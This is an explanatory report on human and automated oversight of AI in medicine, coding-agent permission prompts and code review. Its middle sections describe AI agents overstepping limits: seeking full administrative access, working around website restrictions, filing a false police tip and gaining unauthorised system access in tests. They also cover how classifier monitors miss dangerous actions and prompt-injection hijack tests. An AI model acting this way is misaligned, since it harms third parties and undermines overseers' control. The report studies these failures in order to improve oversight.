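In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system newer than GPT-4o. It coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and debate possible diagnoses. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, against 36% for generalist doctors who could look things up. On more ordinary emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

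The comparison is fairer than Microsoft's first, in 2025, when an earlier version of the system scored 85% and the doctors 20%. Microsoft had forbidden those doctors to consult search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. The new study still leaves out the specialists who would normally handle such difficult cases, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) notes. It was also a simulation that did not measure patient outcomes, though Microsoft plans a hospital study, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Despite these limitations, the gap is still 47 points, and a generalist reviewing this system's diagnoses would be checking something that is right more than twice as often as she is.

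Some critics conclude that doctors should not review AI diagnoses. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* sets out their argument that doctors dismiss correct suggestions that conflict with their first impression and accept wrong ones that fit it, so a human reviewer adds noise. Under the formula for residual error, even a low rate of wrong overrides can cancel the benefit of review. Suppose an AI is wrong in 17% of cases and a doctor catches a third of its errors, as in the portal experiment. The doctor then corrects 5.7 diagnoses per 100, but review makes the results worse if the doctor also overturns more than about 7% of the AI's correct diagnoses. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, participants went against at least 9.5% of the correct labels.

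That calculation combines numbers from very different tasks, so it illustrates the risk but does not predict a result. Recognising a good diagnosis is also easier than producing one. A doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may see that it explains her patient's symptoms, or that it leaves a test result unexplained. Her catch rate therefore can't be inferred from her 36%, and measuring it would require an experiment in which doctors review this system's answers. Still, a hospital should not assume that adding a doctor makes a diagnosis more accurate.

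Besides improving accuracy, a doctor can supply context that the AI lacks. Simulated patients answer the system's questions from a complete case file, but a real patient may not mention that he stopped taking his tablets because he couldn't afford them. Sometimes it is even unclear who is writing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test on messages from the portal accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, which parents sometimes write. GPT-4 recognised the parent or other proxy 76% of the time. It rarely disclosed confidential information unprompted, but a reply about contraception could do real harm if the wrong person read it. A doctor who adds missing facts before the AI answers probably does more good than one who reads the answer afterwards, though newer systems may learn to ask for more of those facts themselves.

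A better diagnosis doesn't replace the patient's consent. An AI may correctly identify a tumour and the operation most likely to remove it, but an 85-year-old patient may still prefer six months at home to a long recovery in hospital. The decision is his, and someone has to explain the choice and make sure he understands it. An AI can help explain it, and patients may feel less rushed than they would with a busy doctor. A doctor who discusses the decision with him is still useful, even if she never changes a diagnosis.

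The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI output before anyone acts on it, according to BMJ Future Health (2026). Thirteen of the papers that Strong and colleagues reviewed say that the clinician remains responsible. But their review also describes a mismatch between responsibility and control, because vendors and hospitals decide what the AI highlights, which cases it puts first and how much time the doctor has.

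A lawyer who signs a false citation could have looked it up, but a doctor who accepts a wrong label on a heart sound may have had no comparable check in the consulting room, and nobody had told the participants in the trial that the AI was failing. It is reasonable to hold a doctor responsible for ordering a further test when a patient looks ill. It is much less reasonable to expect her to detect a fault in the software, since she sees a handful of cases while the hospital or the developer can compare thousands. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) had already warned against relying on doctors' vigilance to catch such faults in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*.

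Nicholson Price, one of the law professors who described the MABA-MABA trap, wants regulators to evaluate medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use (*Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). He is partly concerned about access to care. A system that is safe only when an attentive specialist supervises it is of little use to a clinic that has no specialist, and many of that clinic's patients would realistically get no diagnosis without unsupervised AI. His proposal would at least establish how accurate the AI is before anyone relies on a doctor to correct it. The clinic would still have to arrange separately for someone to explain the options to patients and answer for the treatment.

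## People approving the actions of coding agents

A coding agent writes software by editing files and running commands on a programmer's computer. Some commands can delete work or send private data to outsiders, so many agents ask the programmer for permission before acting. She may have to make dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day, often in the middle of other work.

### What the programmer sees

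A permission prompt shows the user an agent's proposed action and lets them allow or refuse it. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for permission by default before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

Most approval prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). The command often doesn't reveal its effect. If it starts a script, for example, the user has to open the script to find out what she is approving.

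*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to decide.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. The steps users take to avoid the prompts are more informative. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that lets some commands through without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

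Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, and users see it when they are already thinking about the task. The rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous ones, because they may reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

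### From asking the user to checking automatically

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which software decides whether an action can go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure:

1. Actions that only read information go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later.
2. Most other actions go to a classifier, which is a second language model that decides whether to allow or block them. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision.
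3. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the case before making a final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. Auto mode blocked the attempt because the role gave far more access than the person had asked for.

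In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but had mistaken something the user said for consent. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise every deletion that might tidy it.

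Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers on 14 August 2026. A later version made it the starting mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Auto mode moves the programmer from in the loop to on the loop, though she can still set rules in advance about what the agent may do.

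### One dangerous command for each tester

Anthropic justified the new default partly with an experiment that used seeded errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

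The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

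Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. That is only about half a percentage point more than the classifier would have stopped alone. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a user would have to answer about 175,000 prompts to stop one dangerous command that the classifier would have missed.

If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, based on their average catch rate of 13.6%. They caught six, about 5%, so these commands were probably harder for people to recognise too. The calculation also assumes that testers would behave the same way with the classifier in place, but they might read even less carefully if they knew that software had already checked each command.

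The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline looks like approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the testers' misses. If they had all refused commands at the early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands and still let 874 through.

*Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026) quotes Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, who describes a steeper decline. He says people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions will do a good job at first, then an okay job, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Anthropic's testers were already doing a poor job near the start. Hembree notes that Amazon sells the services on which customers run agents, so it would benefit commercially if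 they dropped human checkpoints.

### How much the experiment proves

Anthropic has a similar interest, because it sells Claude Code and agents get more done when they don't wait for permission. The testers also had no stake in the code, so they may have read prompts less closely than a developer whose own customer database is at risk, although they did know they were being evaluated.

The test design may also have favoured the classifier. The researchers inserted each dangerous command from outside, so the tester's own requests probably wouldn't seem to authorise it. The classifier's known weakness is mistaking a vague request for consent, and it missed more of the real cases (17%) than of the inserted ones (11%). Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used. If it used only a few, a different selection could change the 89% catch rate considerably.

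A catch rate also means little without a false alarm rate, since a tester who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for the experiment. The classifier's 0.4% false alarm rate on Anthropic employees' work suggests that it does not catch dangerous commands just by blocking everything, but that figure comes from an earlier test on different actions.

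The decline over a session may also have another explanation. Anthropic does not say that it randomized when the dangerous command appeared, so testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the beginning.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Developers who follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves would put some of the riskiest sessions in the manual group, which could explain at least part of the gap even if the classifier were no better than a person.

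Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran synthetic attacks against the classifier, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a second set it had withheld.

In another evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through material it read succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against the same Claude models with permission checks switched off, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves.

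These weaknesses make the exact figures uncertain, but they probably don't reverse the comparison. To match the classifier, people with a stake in the code would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. Anthropic compares auto mode only with the way a typical user clicks through prompts, and describes it as "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure".

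### When people do better

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) obtained a much better result for human approval. The 113 participants had no professional software background and supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as spending money and sending messages. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance as the rule for each of four kinds of action.

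The group with rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the excessive actions. The group that approved each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more, or roughly 60%, and the group with automated review blocked 14.5 points more, or roughly 54%. The difference between those two groups is small compared with the study's margins of error of 11 to 12 points, so it doesn't establish that people did better than automated review. The study does show that people asked about every action can catch far more than 13.6%.

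Several differences between the experiments could explain this. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions. The prompts described the actions in ordinary language, and participants had practised on examples of each kind beforehand. More than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A programmer may go through hundreds of harmless commands before a dangerous one. Better wording would help her, but dangerous commands would still be rare.

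The rules failed mainly because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left those decisions for later. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when prompted, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Writing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants were no better at answering the remaining prompts.

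An automated check also depends on what the user has specified. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tests the checkers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on tasks such as cancelling jobs and clearing out old files. As the title indicates, checkers do better when they are told explicitly what the user has authorised. This fits with the misses that Anthropic found in its own classifier. A programmer can probably do more good by specifying which files an agent may delete than by approving its commands one by one.

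Asking the user less often may also make her more careful when it matters. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who gets tired and argues that sending her every risky-looking action can be less safe than sending her only some of them. To illustrate this with Anthropic's figures, suppose a session has 100 commands, one of them dangerous, and the user has a 17% chance of catching it if it is among the first 50 prompts and a 5% chance if it comes later. If the agent asks about every command, she stops the dangerous one 11% of the time on average. If a filter sends her only the ten most suspicious commands, and those include the dangerous one 90% of the time, she stops it about 15% of the time.

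Both results are poor, and a filter that accurate could block all ten commands and let the user release the safe ones. Auto mode does roughly this. Her mistakes then matter less, because a command she overlooks stays blocked.

### How developers divide the work

Some experienced developers already reserve their attention for certain kinds of action. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three companies that use auto mode. Anthropic published the interviews and had reason to choose satisfied customers, but the exceptions those customers make are still informative.

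Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his own coding, often with three or four sessions running at once. When Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Chad Kunsman at the software company Gusto turns off auto mode when an agent is working on live infrastructure and checks every action by hand. He weighs the time he would save against how catastrophic a mistake could be.

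All three review actions that are hard to undo or that affect someone else, and these actions are few enough for a person to read properly. Human review can stop real harm under these conditions. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, for example, a human reviewer stopped a harmful contribution.

Amazon uses what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record that it acted on behalf of a named employee, who remains responsible for the result. This may make people more careful about what they delegate, but someone still has to find any mistakes, as with lawyers' signatures.

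### Finding out afterwards

Developers can also review an agent's actions afterwards by searching its transcripts, the records of what it read and did. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Claude sometimes submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, and sometimes worked around a restriction to reach data. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and notified the agencies.

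One of these cases took months to come to light. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Whoever wrote its instructions had apparently not considered tip forms. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report as saying that they "did not rule out form submissions".

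Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police had not known about it; their records showed it marked as spam, and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". If the tip had looked more credible, detectives could have spent weeks on it before anyone at Anthropic knew it existed.

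*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This prevents a repeat in those evaluations without relying on a person to notice it.

Such searches are slow and can miss things, partly because there are so many transcripts. In July Anthropic disclosed that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of relevant transcripts, which staff came across in August while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January.

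Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts would need about 77 working years, so people could check at most a sample of Claude's conclusions. Even a complete search would have revealed the January incident only after the damage was done.

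Anthropic has therefore added a check that runs during tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Unlike a permission prompt, the alert is sent only when there is some reason to think something is wrong, and the agent has already stopped by then.

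### The time it takes to supervise agents

Even better alerts take time to review, and people's time is limited. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents that the company's employees use interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce.

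They also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything her agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

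Reading everything the agents wrote in a week would take 424 hours, but a week has only 168. An engineer who set aside eight hours a week for reading would cover about 2% of it. Much of the output is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, so the necessary reading would take less time. But the estimate assumes 250 words a minute, which is a pace for ordinary prose, and checking code for mistakes takes longer than reading it.

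In *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Claude sessions spent 80% of their elapsed time waiting for human input. Without any waiting, the same work would finish five times as fast, which gives a company a strong incentive to remove approvals whether or not they catch problems. Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs much less than an idle engineer, so it may be reasonable to let an agent wait while a person considers a decision that deserves thought.

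The share of employees' interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, though the share of working hours may differ. Some employees now use one agent to sort other agents' requests or review their output.

This sorting is necessary because agents are bad at indicating what is urgent. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they report a bleeding finger. Permission prompts have the same problem when they show harmless and destructive commands in the same format.

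Junior staff, who might learn to do this supervision, also fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, while hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy. Hochstein worries that an industry without junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones, much as Bainbridge worried about later generations of plant operators. The engineers who now judge agents' work mostly learned by writing code themselves, and their successors may have had much less practice.

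## Code review at a company that doubled its output

Apart from permission prompts, a colleague usually also reviews agent-written code before it joins the product. At one software company that told its developers to double their output with AI, the volume of code to review tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half.

### What review is for

Developers usually work on a separate copy of a program's code, called a branch. When a developer finishes a change, she opens a pull request to ask colleagues to inspect it before someone merges it into the main version. A reviewer comments on particular lines, the author revises them, and the reviewer accepts or rejects the result.

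Suppose a developer at the online shop changes the code that calculates refund deadlines. A reviewer might notice that it gives the wrong date in leap years. She also learns how the shop calculates deadlines, which helps if the code fails while its author is on holiday.

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) classified hundreds of review comments at Microsoft and found that reviews were less about defects than people expected. Developers give finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, but reviews also spread knowledge, kept teams aware of each other's work and produced alternative solutions. A company that replaces human reviewers therefore has to consider what its staff were learning from reviews, as well as which bugs they were catching.

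### The order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies an unnamed mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. The researchers obtained records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

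The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI. This removes lasting differences between developers, which matters because early adopters were already unusually productive. The researchers also subtracted the change in output over the same months among developers whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached roughly 1.5 times its earlier level as use accumulated.

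The rest of the doubling happened for everyone at the same time, in early 2026, so the comparison cannot show whether AI caused it. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and some stricter methods gave smaller estimates. There is good evidence of a gain, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Developers splitting changes to meet such a target was probably not the main reason for the gain, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers also worked about one extra day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't show that the added code was useful, and AI may write longer code for the same job.

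### Who reviewed the extra code

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues separate reviews in which a person wrote a comment from silent approvals, in which the reviewer accepted the change without writing anything. The median reviewer kept writing comments on about three pull requests a month, but roughly doubled her silent approvals. Scaling the company's figures to 100 pull requests before the order shows what happened to the total:

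| | Before the order | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved silently | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People at the company therefore commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share with comments fell from 39% to 21%. But nine times as many pull requests went through without any human review. A reviewer who approved a change without commenting may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, or may have just clicked approve, and the records don't show which. Still, the changes had become longer, so careful reviewers would probably have found more to comment on.

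Pull requests that received a commented review also took longer to merge. Before the increase in volume, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from first commit (the first saved piece of work) to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays eased mainly because more pull requests merged without a commented review.

These review figures follow one company over time, with no comparison company. He et al. can show that review changed as output grew, but not that every company would respond the same way.

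### How much a team can review

A simple formula gives the share of output that a team can review properly. Let R be the number of reviewers, H the hours each can spend, N the number of pull requests, and t the hours that a proper review takes. The share is

S = min(1, RH / Nt)

The minimum caps the share of work reviewed at 100%, even when a team has time to spare. Suppose ten reviewers each have eight hours a week and a proper review takes half an hour. They can review 160 pull requests a week. If the volume grows 3.1 times, to 496, proper reviews take 248 hours. A team that has grown to fifteen reviewers has 120 hours, enough for 48% of the work (1.5 ÷ 3.1).

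That figure assumes that each pull request takes as long to review as before, which is optimistic because the median pull request grew by 74%. If reading time grew in proportion, the share reviewed would fall to about 28%. Even if pull requests had stayed the same size, reviewing all of them would require each reviewer to spend about 16.5 hours a week instead of eight, or to work twice as fast without missing more errors.

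The company's coverage of commented reviews started at 39%, not 100%. Applying the same ratio to that figure gives 19%, close to the 21% that He and colleagues observed. This agreement mostly follows from each reviewer continuing to comment at about the same rate, so it is not an independent test of the formula.

Lower coverage reduces the overall catch rate even if reviewers remain just as careful, but choosing well which pull requests to review can recover much of the loss. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of defects in the pull requests they review properly and none in the rest. If they choose 48% of pull requests at random, they catch about 38% of all defects. If they can identify the 48% that contain four fifths of the defects, they catch 64%.

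### Whether other projects show the same decline

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters from late 2025 to mid-2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

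They found a smaller decline in human review than He and colleagues did. People formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, the same as in early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. The rate was much lower only among 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, which the researchers call fleet operators. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' pull requests, down from about 50%. Among repositories active throughout the period, the median was 40%.

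Human commenting fell much more widely. Compared with early 2024, reviewers in mid-2026 wrote 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on AI-assisted pull requests and 46% as many on other pull requests. Meanwhile, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, or 2.83 times as much. Multiplying 2.83 by 0.46 gives 1.3, so the number of comments per contributor may have changed fairly little. This is a rough calculation across different groups, but the result resembles the steady number of commented reviews at He and colleagues' company.

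Comments per line are an imperfect measure of attention. If AI writes in ten lines what a person would write in five, an equally careful review will produce half as many comments per line. Bodkin and colleagues also detected AI in only 17% of pull requests by the end, a figure they treat as a minimum. Many of the changes counted as unassisted may have involved AI, which would help explain why comments on them fell too.

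*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend on GitHub, a site where developers share code. The proportion of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. Developers seem to have become more cautious about merging agents' work unchecked.

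Part of the disagreement comes from deciding who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who assigned the agent the task examined the result. Agent-written code has a higher rate of independent review than human-written code if she counts as a reviewer, and a lower rate if she counts as the author. Counting her as the author seems better for measuring independent scrutiny, because she may have given the agent the wrong instructions. Even a comment from someone else may not be an evaluation. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that a substantial share of human comments on agents' pull requests steer the agent, for example by giving it another task.

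### Whether the missing reviews mattered

A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier change, usually because something broke. At the company in He and colleagues' study, reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. That share should have risen if less human review had let much more faulty code through.

He and colleagues also looked for later repairs. In the seven days after an AI-authored pull request was merged, the developer who submitted it was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there. The remaining difference of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance, so these developers appeared to be more active in general rather than especially busy fixing mistakes.

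One explanation is that much of the human review had been unnecessary. Half the company's pull requests were getting silent approvals before the order, and some of those approvals may never have prevented a defect. Automated reviewers may also have found the bugs that people used to find. In that case, the company would still need code review, but people would not have to do it.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that has reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged over 331,000. It combines fixed rules, a model that predicts the risk of an incident, and a language model that reads the code. The language model can approve a change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and every part of the change belongs to a safe category, such as removing unused code. RADAR's changes were reverted at a third of the rate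 of other changes and led to production incidents (failures in the live service) at a fiftieth of the rate.

But Meta chose those changes because they looked safe. Adams and colleagues give an example in which the risk model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The remaining 90% would contain 40% of the harmful changes, so their incident rate would be about one thirteenth of the flagged group's, even if people reviewed both groups the same way. RADAR's record is good evidence that software can pick out changes that need little human attention, but it doesn't show that the other changes can go without human review.

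Alternatively, fewer human reviews may have done harm that doesn't show up in reverts. Developers revert a change when it fails soon and visibly. A security hole may go unnoticed until someone exploits it, and a clumsy design may only slow down next year's work. A team can also fix a bug with a new change instead of reverting the old one, which is more attractive when an agent can write the fix in minutes.

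One figure from the company fits this explanation. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026, AI use had multiplied the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer by 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests of all kinds. They could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. They identified fixes partly by their titles, and AI tools write more consistent titles than people do, so some of the increase may come from better labelling.

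Developers elsewhere report similar problems. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those asked, 40% said they now see subtly incorrect code more often, and 26% said less often. One interviewee described a fix that solved its intended problem but would have damaged how nearly everyone viewed their email, which the team noticed only after merging it.

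The survey also suggests that review now teaches people less. Respondents agreed by 62% to 19% that their exchanges with authors feel less like mentoring. They were split on whether review had become less valuable for understanding the codebase, with 43% agreeing and 38% disagreeing. These are developers' impressions, and only about 9% of those invited answered. They make a loss of knowledge plausible but don't show how much harm it does.

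On balance, the company's figures are fairly strong evidence against a sudden rise in faulty code. They provide little evidence about security or maintainability, and none about whether its developers still understand the product. He et al. draw a similarly limited conclusion. The flat revert rate doesn't justify dropping human review everywhere.

### What data would settle it

The most useful evidence would come from a randomised trial. A company could take pull requests that qualify for automated approval and send a random half to human reviewers as well. It would record incidents, security flaws and repair time for at least a year. If human review of these changes is unnecessary, the two groups should do about equally well. If its benefits appear slowly, the group without it should fall behind over time. Random assignment matters because reviewers otherwise concentrate on risky changes,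 which can make careful review appear to cause failures.

The company would also need to trace each defect to the change that introduced it. He et al. did not have the company's issue tracker or records of which files each pull request changed, so they could only look for later fixes by the same author in the same repository. Bodkin et al. cite a proposal for AI developers to record each defect's severity, how long it took to find, and how much human and automated review the code had received.

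A company could get an answer sooner by seeding errors in code and testing human and automated reviewers on the same ones. Many existing tests instead score an AI reviewer by how closely its comments match human reviewers' comments. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) criticises this method because human comments include trivial complaints and miss real problems. An AI would lose marks for finding a bug that every human reviewer overlooked.

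Someone has to test understanding directly, because bugs and reverts don't measure it. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for leading AI developers. Independent auditors would choose an important piece of work and question the people responsible, who would have to explain it without AI help. If nobody could explain a critical part, the company would have to pause any release that depended on it.

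Such audits could cover a random sample of projects. If a fraction f of all projects would fail, the chance that n audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)^n. A 99% chance takes 17 audits if a quarter of projects would fail, and 90 if one in 20 would. No company has yet tried the scheme, and developers might cram for the questions, though short notice would make that harder. To learn whether having fewer human reviews caused the loss of understanding, a company would also have to compare teams with different amounts of human review.

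### How reviewers are adapting

Companies and open-source projects disagree about how much human review to keep. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction at the software company StrongDM that code "must not be reviewed by humans". Guidelines from Debian, a volunteer-run operating system, require human review of every pull request.

Most developers in their survey work somewhere between these positions. Respondents said, by 71% to 14%, that their reviews had shifted toward larger questions, such as whether a change has a sensible design or solves the right problem. This is partly an improvement, since AI can deal with many small faults first, but some reviewers skip the details because they don't have time. Respondents also said, by 56% to 22%, that it had become harder to keep up with the volume.

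AI review does not seem to have solved that problem. Most respondents thought it made their reviews better and faster, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. More than half also said that AI comments missed something important at least half the time.

Respondents most often favoured having authors check their own work, by hand or with AI, before asking a colleague to review it. In the capacity formula, this reduces t, the time each review takes, because the reviewer no longer has to find mistakes the author could have found. It also makes the author more likely to understand the code. Interviewees complained that some authors could explain a choice only by saying the AI had made it.

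Some reviewers now refuse to start until a pull request meets certain conditions. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 64.9% of respondents said they put off AI-authored pull requests with vague descriptions, and 51% put off very large ones that the author had not divided into clear parts. Evidence that a known person would maintain the code was a requirement for 41.8%. Only 8.4% said they try to review everything fairly regardless of such problems. These rules return some of the work to the author. Tests or mathematical proofs can also replace some of the reading.

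### More code, fewer extra releases

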